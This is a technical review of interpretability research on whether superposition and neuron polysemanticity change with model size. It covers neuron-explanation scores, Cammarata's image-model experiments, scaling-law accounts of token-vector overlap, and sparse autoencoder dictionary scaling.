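| Features that use each neuron | 1 | 50 |

Layer A has no superposition, and layer B has ten features per neuron. The keep-the-strongest test would give the same result for both, as long as the two features active in layer B use different neurons.

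A rising count of neurons per token is just as ambiguous, because a larger model may represent more features in each token or use more neurons for each feature. The small effect of removing one French neuron from Pythia 6.9B might suggest the latter. A falling share of neurons is even weaker evidence, because adding neurons that never fire would lower the share without changing how the model represents anything.

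Real models seem to contain both arrangements. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. One neuron can also contribute to several facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about the password cracker John the Ripper. The test would count this neuron once on either prompt.

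Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. In the later layers of Gemma 3, entries that closely match one neuron account for 58% of the dictionary's activity in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. Such matches are much rarer in early layers. The increase with scale may mean that one neuron per feature becomes more common in larger models, but it may also arise because the dictionaries stayed the same size while the number of neurons grew, which left less room for anything besides copies of neurons.

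Sparse activity doesn't require meaningful features in the training data. Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels, on random images, and on an endless supply of random image-label pairs, and the models' activations still became sparse. With random labels, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active. They suspect that training itself causes the sparsity, and they prove for a simplified network that the first training updates push activations down.

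Sparsity may still influence how features are arranged. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small models that were forced during training to use only a few neurons at a time. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for neurons in an ordinary model of the same width and 50% for random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models were trained without this constraint, and the larger ones use more neurons at once than the smaller ones.

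## Whether single neurons are easier to explain in larger models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In its experiments, such descriptions became less accurate as models grew, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models dedicated more of their neurons to single concepts. Researchers have since described neurons in much larger models with far more success, but they used better tools on newer models, so size may not be the reason.

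### Scoring a description by simulation

GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what a neuron responds to, based on the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activate it most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

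Bills and colleagues used this correlation as a cheap substitute for a stricter test, in which the guesses replace the neuron's real activations while the model runs. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the stricter score as

1 − E[D(simulated)] / E[D(average)]

Here D(simulated) is how far the model's predictions move when the guessed activations replace the true ones, and D(average) is how far they move when the neuron's average activation is used instead. An explanation scores 1 if its guesses leave the predictions unchanged and 0 if they move the predictions as far as the average does.

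The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. In layer 10, the average explanation score was 0.147, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

A neuron that responds to many unrelated things would get a low score, but so would a neuron that responds to one thing and has a vague explanation. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on n unrelated, equally rare things, and the explanation describes one of them perfectly. The correlation is then about 1/√n, or 0.5 for a neuron that responds to four things. Now suppose the neuron responds to one thing, but the explanation is too broad, and the neuron fires on only a fraction q of the tokens that the explanation predicts. The correlation is then about √q, or 0.5 if the neuron fires on a quarter of them.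 Bills and colleagues noticed during the project that GPT-4's explanations were overly broad.

### Why the scores fell with size

Atkinson and Feucht reported that explanation scores dropped steeply as the explained model grew. More sharing of neurons could explain the drop, but so could several aspects of the method.

Neuron splitting is one reason that neurons in larger models can get lower explanation scores. A small model may have a single neuron for capital letters, while a larger model has several, each for a particular use of capitals. If GPT-4 describes each of the larger model's neurons simply as "capital letters", they will all score worse than the small model's neuron.

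Scores also vary with depth, and within GPT-2 XL they fell in later layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so the average score over a whole model may fall even if neurons at a given depth are as easy to explain as in smaller models.

The explainer's ability also stayed the same as the models being explained grew. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scores rose with the ability of the explaining model, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. If larger models compute subtler concepts, an explainer of fixed ability will do worse on their neurons even when each neuron represents only one concept.

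Neurons that fire rarely are hard to score on random text, because a sample may contain few or no activations to predict. In the OPT family, live neurons fired less often in larger models. OpenAI also reports that explanation scores improved when it trained the models being explained with different activation functions.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in layer 10 that were easier to explain than its neurons. They started from random directions and alternated between explaining each direction and adjusting it to raise its score. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Superposition could produce this gap, because features that share neurons lie along directions other than the neurons' own. But the search optimized only the directions for their scores, not the neurons, and features rotated away from the neurons would produce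 a gap even without superposition.

Even a high score doesn't show that a neuron does what its explanation implies. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests this by intervention. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, a researcher can ask the model for the year after a given one, replace the neuron's activation with its value on another input, and check whether the answer changes as expected. Even the top-scoring 0.6% of explanations for GPT-2 XL's neurons were far from faithful.

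### Image models across a 300-fold range of sizes

Cammarata started the explanation project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that he and many others misread the early evidence for superposition. His most direct evidence about size comes from image models. He improved the architecture of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, and trained versions of it across a 300-fold range in size. He judged them broadly legible at every size, but the concepts were more specific in larger networks. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

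Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay, describes an extreme version of this experiment. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information can't bypass it. All ten neurons were still interpretable, but each covered more features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a more elaborate set.

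Cammarata's account differs from the superposition account on what happens when a network has too few neurons. In the superposition account, a small layer still represents fine distinctions by having unrelated features share neurons. In Cammarata's, the layer loses those distinctions and uses each neuron for a broad group of related things. A small layer would then represent few features, and the number of features per neuron could stay near one at every size.

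The ten-neuron layer fits his account, but the toy models could also produce it. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with too little capacity represents correlated features as their sum, and detectors for curves at neighbouring angles are probably correlated, since one curved edge can activate several of them. A better test would be to train a probe on all ten neurons together to see whether it can recover a curve's angle. If it can, the layer has kept distinctions that no single neuron shows. If even a nonlinear probe fails, the layer has probably lost them.

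Cammarata also reinterprets the examples that first persuaded him and others. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now interprets it as detecting a V shape that both share, and it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped jets of water. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. He now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. Leiphone adds that these neurons respond to things that face the camera symmetrically, and that the earlier method for generating example images tended to produce dogs because the training data contained so many.

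He knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition in this way. The closest candidate in a language model may be the three Pythia neurons that jointly identify "social security". Each also fires on many unrelated phrases that are hard to describe as one broad concept. But Gurnee and colleagues showed that an observer can recover the phrase from the three neurons, not that a later part of the model does so. This leaves open Cammarata's objection to the car example, that nothing in the model uses the combination.

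Extending the image results to language is also risky. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, whereas a language model has to handle an enormous number of rare names, phrases and facts. In the toy models, a long tail of rare features can keep features densely packed no matter how wide the layer becomes.

An earlier study of image models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023), found no benefit from size either. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the task easier, and no model beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The task seemed somewhat harder with the newest models.

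That last finding appears to contradict Cammarata, who considers the later layers of the original InceptionV1 unusually messy and finds modern architectures much clearer. But the two used different tests. In the earlier study, a participant who sees both cats and cars among the strongly activating examples can choose correctly on a new cat or car without knowing what the neuron represents. Cammarata asks whether a researcher can say what the examples have in common, and he uses newer tools to find out. The nine models in the earlier study also differed in architecture and training, so it isolates size less well than his 300-fold series does. Neither study found that larger image models had more interpretable neurons.

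### What "one main job" means in a language model

Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. For language models, Cammarata's preliminary estimate, based on Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Counting poles separately affects estimates of features per neuron. If one-job poles were spread at random, 81% of neurons would have one main job on each pole, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the two jobs are unrelated, such a neuron holds two features as opposite directions, as in the smallest toy model of superposition. It makes more sense to count one feature when the poles are two ends of one scale, such as pointed and round shapes. Some neurons effectively use only one pole. According to Shone and Dunlap, the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes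 "John" does so only through its negative activations.

The estimate also depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron that fires most strongly on Donald Trump fires more weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons gradually broadening in this way, which he calls recursive generalization. He gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

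If Cammarata is right, the things that share a neuron are related by history rather than convenience, and a researcher has a much better chance of understanding them. But related things can still be separate features. A model that treats Trump and MAGA hats differently represents them as two features, however closely related they are. A neuron can therefore have one main job in Cammarata's sense and still take part in superposition, as long as the model can use other neurons to tell the related features apart.

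Goodfire's companion paper examines neurons in more detail, but in only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later parts of the model use its output, then group cases that work the same way into modes. From these modes, they conclude that most neurons have one dominant job. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

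They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- In passages where the neuron was strongly active, simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- The descriptions allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

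These results are far better than those for GPT-2 XL, though the scores aren't directly comparable. Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is easier than distinguishing them from near misses. The simulation test also focuses on strong activations, while the older correlation covers weak ones too. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by reporting that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But a description could be accurate throughout that range and still miss a weaker or rarer feature.

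Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied neurons' outputs, the vectors they add to the residual stream. If a neuron's vector carried two unrelated concepts, other neurons would have to cancel one whenever only the other was needed. Such mixtures were rare in their samples, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic from its inputs but have a simple effect. For example, the "John" neuron promotes the word "John" in both of the facts they examined, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

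A follow-up by the same researchers, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests that these readings are accurate enough to be useful. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

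Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She argues that a model near full capacity needs to compress features much more in the stream than among the neurons, and that compressing them in both places would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more capacity than the compression saved. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into parts, in which the MLP layers had fewer active parts than neurons. If she is right, neurons could be easy to explain at every model size, and any change in superposition with scale would have to occur in the stream.

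### Newer models or larger models

Cammarata's essay recalls two discouraging results from 2023, which look like the start of a trend when placed next to his own estimate:

| Model | Size | Year of study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's small transformer | One layer | 2023 | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a scale of interpretability |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion parameters | 2023 | 1.7% of neurons had an explanation that captured over half of their variance |
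| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion parameters | 2026 | About 90% of poles had one main job |

But every row uses a different measure, and the last one benefits from three years of better tools. Tools alone can reverse a conclusion. For example, Arora and colleagues found that neurons look as sparse as learned features when researchers measure activations inside the MLP layer instead of at its output. Architecture can have just as large an effect, as it did in the improvements to InceptionV1, which left size and training data unchanged.

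The evidence that neurons in modern models are interpretable is much stronger than the evidence that neurons are more interpretable in larger models. Cammarata reports similar results for Qwen3-32B and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If so, interpretability changes little or not at all over that range, though with 90% of poles already in the best category, the measure might be too coarse to detect a trend. Leiphone quotes him as telling a reader that better-performing models are easier to interpret. Better models are often larger, but they also differ in design and training, and his image series suggests that size mainly changes how specific the concepts are.

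Other researchers have questioned how much the new findings establish, in replies collected by *MIT Technology Review* and summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's figure is compatible with a high share of one-job neurons, because knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to explain how millions of them produce an answer. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

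testingthewaters (2026) makes a more specific criticism in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which documents Goodfire's results are based on and proposing tests on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The choice of text also matters when comparing models of different sizes. If larger models can learn more complicated patterns from a prompt, a larger share of their neurons may do this, and a sample of ordinary text could make those neurons look simpler than they are. inneratom-ai, the group that measured how many neurons models need per token, has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

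### Whether larger models benefit from fewer dedicated neurons

In *Learning from Emergence* (2023), Wang and colleagues hypothesise that models improve as they grow partly because monosemantic neurons become rarer, and that such neurons limit the performance of large models. They propose a training method that inhibits these neurons, and report better results on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

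To find such neurons cheaply during training, they score how unusual a neuron's current activation z is for that neuron:

(z − average)² / variance

A neuron that rarely fires, but fires strongly when it does, gets a high score on those inputs, so the score measures how rarely a neuron fires more than whether it is dedicated to one feature. If a neuron is either on or off, and is on for a share p of inputs, its score when on is (1 − p)/p. A neuron dedicated to French that fires on 10% of inputs scores 9. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated phrases, each in 0.1% of inputs, is on 1% of the time and scores 99, so the method would inhibit this polysemantic neuron before the French one.

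In the French-neuron experiment in Pythia, the larger model depended far less on one such neuron. This does not clearly support the hypothesis, because the larger model may have had more French neurons.

In their 2024 reply, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' conclusion didn't hold for a different model. They then studied preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, and found that monosemanticity rose together with performance. Penalizing correlations between features during this training made activations sparser and improved the results.

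They use low correlation between neurons as a proxy for monosemanticity, but the two can differ. Two neurons dedicated to French fire together and are strongly correlated, so the penalty would discourage them. Conversely, suppose two independent features of equal variance, x₁ and x₂, are rotated by 45 degrees so that each neuron responds to both. The neurons' activations are then proportional to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their covariance is proportional to the variance of x₁ minus the variance of x₂, which is zero, so the penalty would not discourage this mixing.

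The two methods are therefore less opposed than the papers' titles suggest. One discourages rare, strong activations and the other discourages correlated ones, and a network could in principle benefit from both. Both change how a model trains, so a benefit from either wouldn't show whether dedicated neurons become rarer as models grow. The OPT models offer more direct evidence, at least for neurons that detect single tokens. The number of these neurons rose with model size, but they were a tiny share of all neurons even in the largest model, so the claim that larger models have "fewer monosemantic neurons" could still be true if it refers to their share.

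## How the overlap of token vectors falls as models widen

Researchers know exactly which directions in the residual stream to compare at the end of the model, even though neurons are little help in measuring how crowded the stream is and the stream's entries have no built-in meaning. To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies the final residual stream vector by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has as many entries as the model is wide. The dot product of a token's row with the stream vector is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

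*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compares token vectors in models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vectors overlap less in wider models, and loss falls with width at a similar rate. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the overlap causes the part of the loss that falls with width, which would explain why predictions improve so steadily as models grow. But the vocabulary doesn't grow with the model, so the comparison can't show whether larger models pack their other features more densely.

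### Weight decay and the degree of superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore start from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n features into m dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. They make some features more common than others by setting the probability that feature i is active proportional to i^−α. A larger α makes this probability fall more steeply as i increases.

They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies a feature's vector by 1 − ηγ, in addition to the usual update. The usual update lengthens the vectors of common features more, because they are active more often, while decay shrinks all vectors at the same rate. With strong decay, the vectors of rare features therefore shrink almost to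 zero. When γ is negative, the extra step instead pushes vectors towards length one, so even the rarest features are still represented by a direction.

Liu, Liu and Gore call the first outcome weak superposition, in which the network represents only the most common features, and their directions overlap little. In strong superposition, it represents all the features, and their directions overlap.

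### How loss falls with width in each regime

In the simplest case of weak superposition, the m most common features get one dimension each and the network ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to how often the ignored features occur. For α above 1 and a long list of features, this is

Σ_{i>m} i^−α ≈ m^−(α−1) / (α − 1)

so loss falls with width with an exponent of α − 1. As in the quantization hypothesis, the power law in the loss comes directly from a power law in the data.

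In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. If the directions are evenly spread, the squared overlap and the loss both fall as 1/m, where m is the model width. Which features are common has little effect on the loss, because all pairs overlap about equally.

If frequencies fall steeply enough, the most common features take more than an equal share of the space and the overlaps are no longer even. In the simulations, the exponent then approached 2(α − 1). The two expressions for strong superposition meet at α = 1.5:

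| α | Exponent, weak superposition | Exponent, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | About 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| 2 | 1 | About 2 |

The 1/m law also assumes that wider models don't activate more features on each input. Guo and colleagues later found that, above the critical width, loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

### Measurements in four model families

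To apply the theory to real models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token in OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The models represented rare tokens too, whereas in weak superposition the rows for those tokens would have almost no length. After scaling every row to length one, they found that the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width.

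Fitting the models' measured loss with a constant plus a term that falls as a power of width gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At 0.91, making a model eight times as wide cuts the width-dependent part of the loss to about 15% of its original size, compared with 12.5% for an exponent of 1.

Weak superposition of tokens would produce a much slower fall. If token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1, close to the measured value, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, those outside the 512 most common make up about 40% of text, and those outside the 4,096 most common about 22%. A model of width m that represented only the m most common tokens would therefore reduce this loss by a factor of 1.8 when its width grew from 512 to 4,096, whereas the fitted exponent implies a factor of 6.6.

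A second estimate comes from Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and training data. The published fit relates loss to the number of parameters with an exponent of about 0.35. The number of parameters in those models grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so Liu, Liu and Gore multiplied the two exponents and obtained 0.88 ± 0.06 for loss against width. This estimate depends on how depth grew with width in those models. If depth had grown in proportion to width, the number of parameters would have grown approximately as the cube of width, and the same 0.35 would have implied an exponent of 1.05.

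### The vocabulary stays the same size

Within a family, small and large models normally use the same vocabulary, so the number of tokens per dimension has to fall as width grows. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens at every size:

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model width | 512 | 4,096 |
| Tokens per dimension | 98 | 12 |
| Smallest possible typical overlap | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| Typical change in another token's score when one token's score rises by 10 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

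The last row assumes that all token vectors have the same length and that the stream vector moves along one token's direction. This movement typically raises or lowers the odds of an unrelated token by a factor of about 1.55 in the narrower model and about 1.16 in the wider one.

If tokens were the only features, superposition at the output would clearly decline as models widened, because each dimension would hold fewer features and they would interfere less. Both models could still be in strong superposition, because the term refers to how completely a model represents its features, not how densely it packs them.

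But the final stream vector can also hold abstract features that no single token stands for, such as "this text is French" or "a quotation is still open". Suppose the 512-dimensional model represents 100,000 of these features and the 4,096-dimensional model represents 2 million. The number of abstract features per dimension would rise from 195 to 488, while the number of tokens per dimension fell from 98 to 12. If both models represented only 100,000 abstract features, the number per dimension would instead fall from 195 to 24, yet each model's output rows could be exactly the same as in the first case.

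The output matrix also provides no direct evidence about earlier layers. Shi and colleagues point out that Liu, Liu and Gore didn't measure the intermediate layers, and that their fit supports an interpretation of the output layer only. A middle layer may hold many features that the model needs for later computation but discards before it chooses a token.

Another problem with treating tokens as features is that the toy model and a language model have different tasks. In the toy model, several features are active together and the network has to recover the strength of each one. A language model has to predict a single next token, and its loss depends on the probability it gives that token. Some overlap between token vectors may even help, because a context that makes "big" likely usually makes "large" likely too.

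Useful overlap of this kind could distort the mean squared overlap in wide models. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens has 50 close relatives, each with an overlap of 0.5. These pairs add 50 × 0.25 / 50,000 = 0.00025 to the mean. That is about an eighth of 1/m at a width of 512, but slightly more than 1/m at 4,096. The mean would then fall more slowly than 1/m, even if interference between unrelated tokens followed the theory exactly.

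### Random vectors pass the same test

When vectors far outnumber dimensions, random vectors overlap about as little as the best-spread ones, so an output matrix could show the same 1/m trend before training. The measured overlaps therefore don't show that training arranged the tokens to reduce interference.

The loss from interference falls as 1/m with or without a careful arrangement, so the theory doesn't depend on one. It does require the model to represent all the tokens, and the lengths of the rows are better evidence of this than their overlaps.

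Very wide models could help distinguish a random arrangement of token vectors from an optimal one. With 50,000 tokens in the 9,216 dimensions of OPT-66B, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is about 18% below 1/m. At a width of 512, it is only 1% below, which would be much harder to detect.

### Other explanations for an exponent near 1

The loss exponent isn't enough to identify its cause either. Token frequencies are too even for weak superposition to explain an exponent of 0.91, but the features that matter most for loss may not be tokens. If those features' frequencies fell with an exponent of 1.91, a model that didn't represent the rarest ones would have the same loss exponent without any interference.

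The loss could also fall as 1/m, where m is the network's width, without superposition or a power law in the data. Bahri and colleagues (2024) show that if a network behaves smoothly as its width approaches infinity, the leading correction for finite width is proportional to 1/m. Wider networks would then have lower loss simply because they are closer to that limit.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, defend the superposition account by arguing that the exponents of scaling laws depend on general mechanisms, while details of data and architecture mainly change the coefficients. They propose

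L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where D is the number of training tokens, ℓ the number of layers, and L₀ the loss that no model could avoid. They attribute the 1/3 to the softmax and the width term to superposition. The formula fits Chinchilla well. For Farseer, a separately developed family, they tested a version in which width and depth combine into a single term for model size, and it also fits well.

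If the training data determined the exponents, they should vary between data sets, so the agreement between model families supports Liu and Gore's hypothesis. But the families were all trained on large collections of human text, whose statistics may be similar enough to produce similar exponents. Liu and Gore acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more verification, and suggest that theories based on data may describe the early part of training, before a model's predictions become confident.

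Shi and colleagues argue that matching exponents are a reason to test the mechanism directly, by checking whether interference predicts how loss changes with width or feature frequencies. One could train models of the same shape on texts with different token frequencies. In strong superposition, the exponent should stay near 1 until the frequency distribution becomes steep, whereas in weak superposition it should change whenever the distribution does.

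### Separating width from depth

The fits by Liu, Liu and Gore used width alone, although wider models usually have more layers too. Depth could therefore account for some of the improvement that they attribute to width. The formula with separate terms for width and depth shows how serious this problem is. From Chinchilla, Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to number of layers is about 64, which implies that c_m is about 128 times c_ℓ. Applying that ratio to the smallest and largest Pythia models in the table gives these losses, in units of c_ℓ:

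| | 70M: width 512, 6 layers | 6.9B: width 4,096, 32 layers | Apparent width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width term | 0.250 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Depth term | 0.167 | 0.031 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.91 |

The combined exponent happens to match the fitted 0.91, but the coefficients come from a different family and the original fit pooled four families. The more serious problem is that a width-only fit would still give an exponent of 0.81 if width had no effect, because deeper models also tend to be wider. An exponent near 1 in such a fit is therefore weak evidence about the effect of width.

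Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, addressed this by jointly fitting the effects of width, depth and training data on loss. They used about 200 data points from Chinchilla, whose models vary enough in shape to separate the terms. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, and the fitted losses differed from the real ones by 0.4% on average. This is considerably better evidence for a 1/m term than the original fit.

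Other model families are less informative. In Farseer's models, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate the width and depth terms. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated each model's loss after unlimited training, then excluded the two smallest models. This left six values for estimating three coefficients, and they call the result less conclusive than their evidence about training time.

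Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues propose a separate mechanism for the depth term, based on measurements of how far each layer turns the residual stream vector. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers turned it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the angle per layer fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They suggest that many layers make similar corrections with partly independent errors. Averaging ℓ independent errors reduces the variance to 1/ℓ of that of a single error, which would produce the observed exponent without any change in superposition.

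This explanation is unsettled. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that the account doesn't explain why the layers become similar, while an earlier theory of simplified attention traces depth scaling to power laws in the data. So depth, like width, has explanations based on general mechanisms and competing ones based on the statistics of text.

### Changing the shape at a fixed size

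In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied width and depth by training small language models in 152 configurations at twelve fixed sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The number of parameters grows roughly as depth times the square of width, so doubling the width at a fixed size leaves room for only about a quarter as many layers.

The best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, which implies that the best width grew only as the power 0.27. If the width and depth terms are both inverse, as Liu and Gore propose, the best depth and width should both grow as the power 1/3. The models may have been too small to show this, since Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. The experiment also didn't fully isolate width, because the number of attention heads and the ratio of MLP width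 to model width changed with the shape.

Sun and colleagues argue that overlaps in a toy model's single compressed layer don't directly describe a deep network, so they measured how the model's output responds to small changes in its input. They combined the strength of these responses and their overlap into one number. At every size from 10 million parameters up, model shapes with lower loss tended to have lower values of this number, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative.

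This measure applies beyond the output matrix, but it doesn't count features, and it can be low just because the model ignores its input. In a toy network trained on 40,000 examples, both the measure and the loss had fallen from their peaks, yet the network did slightly worse than a predictor that always outputs the average training example. That predictor scores zero on the measure because its output never changes.

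The language models in this study read text one byte at a time, so their vocabulary had only 256 entries. A model wider than 256 can give each entry a direction at right angles to all the others, so byte-level models could simply test the token-based explanation. If their width-dependent loss kept falling as 1/m well beyond a width of 256, overlap between output tokens couldn't be the cause, though overlap between more abstract features still could be.

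## Learned feature dictionaries and effective rank across model sizes

The output tokens are a known list, but researchers have to find the other features in the residual stream before they can count them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reconstruct their activations with the same accuracy. This is not good evidence about the number of features per dimension, because the number of dictionary entries can be far from the number of features.

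### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied GPT-2 small and a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that share GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. They took residual stream vectors from a layer three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the others. For a vector x, their autoencoder computes

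z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x′ = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc gives each of the n dictionary entries a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so x′ is the sum of k columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its score, plus an offset b. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Gao and colleagues divide this error by the error from always guessing the average vector, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no improvement over that guess.

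Researchers choose the number of dictionary entries, n, before training, and Shi and colleagues stress that it is distinct from the unknown number of features. Dividing n by the model width would give the number of features per dimension if every entry matched exactly one feature and no feature were missing. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so such a dictionary with 131,072 entries would mean about 171 features per dimension. Gao and colleagues instead asked how many entries a model needs to reach a given error.

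### Larger models need larger dictionaries

With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more entries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues plot these curves without printing an exponent for each model, but they give this fit for GPT-4:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

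At k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 1.49 n^−0.16 + 0.20, where n is the number of dictionary entries. Increasing the dictionary from 131,072 entries to 16.8 million would therefore lower the error from 0.42 to 0.30. The constant 0.20 is the error that would remain however many entries were added.

They also report exponents for GPT-2 small and for random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions:

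| Vectors | Exponent | Growth in dictionary that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | About 0.26 | 14 times |
| GPT-4 | About 0.16 | About 70 times |
| Gaussian noise | 0.04 | About 34 million times |

The first two rows match the trend within the GPT-4 family, although the models differ in more than size and the layers are at different depths.

A wider model could need more dictionary entries without packing its features more densely if its number of features grew only in proportion to its width. OpenAI hasn't published the widths of the GPT-4 family, so the curves can't rule this out.

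Fixing k also puts larger models at a disadvantage. Suppose a typical token activates 30 features in a small model and 100 in a large one. With one dictionary entry per feature, 32 entries could cover all of the token's features in the small model but only about a third of them in the large one. The large model's reconstruction error would be higher even with a perfect dictionary. Larger models use more neurons per token, so they may well have more active features.

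Error is harder to compare across models when k also varies. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with error lowest for Gemma 2 2B, higher for GPT-2 small and highest for Pythia 70M. But about 0.03% of entries were active in the Gemma dictionary, compared with 0.00026% in the Pythia one, and the paper attributes the difference in error to this gap in sparsity.

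The comparison might be fairer if k and n were chosen separately for each model, so that replacing x with x′ damaged every model's predictions by the same amount. Even when x′ comes from GPT-4's largest dictionary, which has 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. In the 2025 conference version, Gao and colleagues add that many entries, especially for GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic, and that texts of 64 tokens may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

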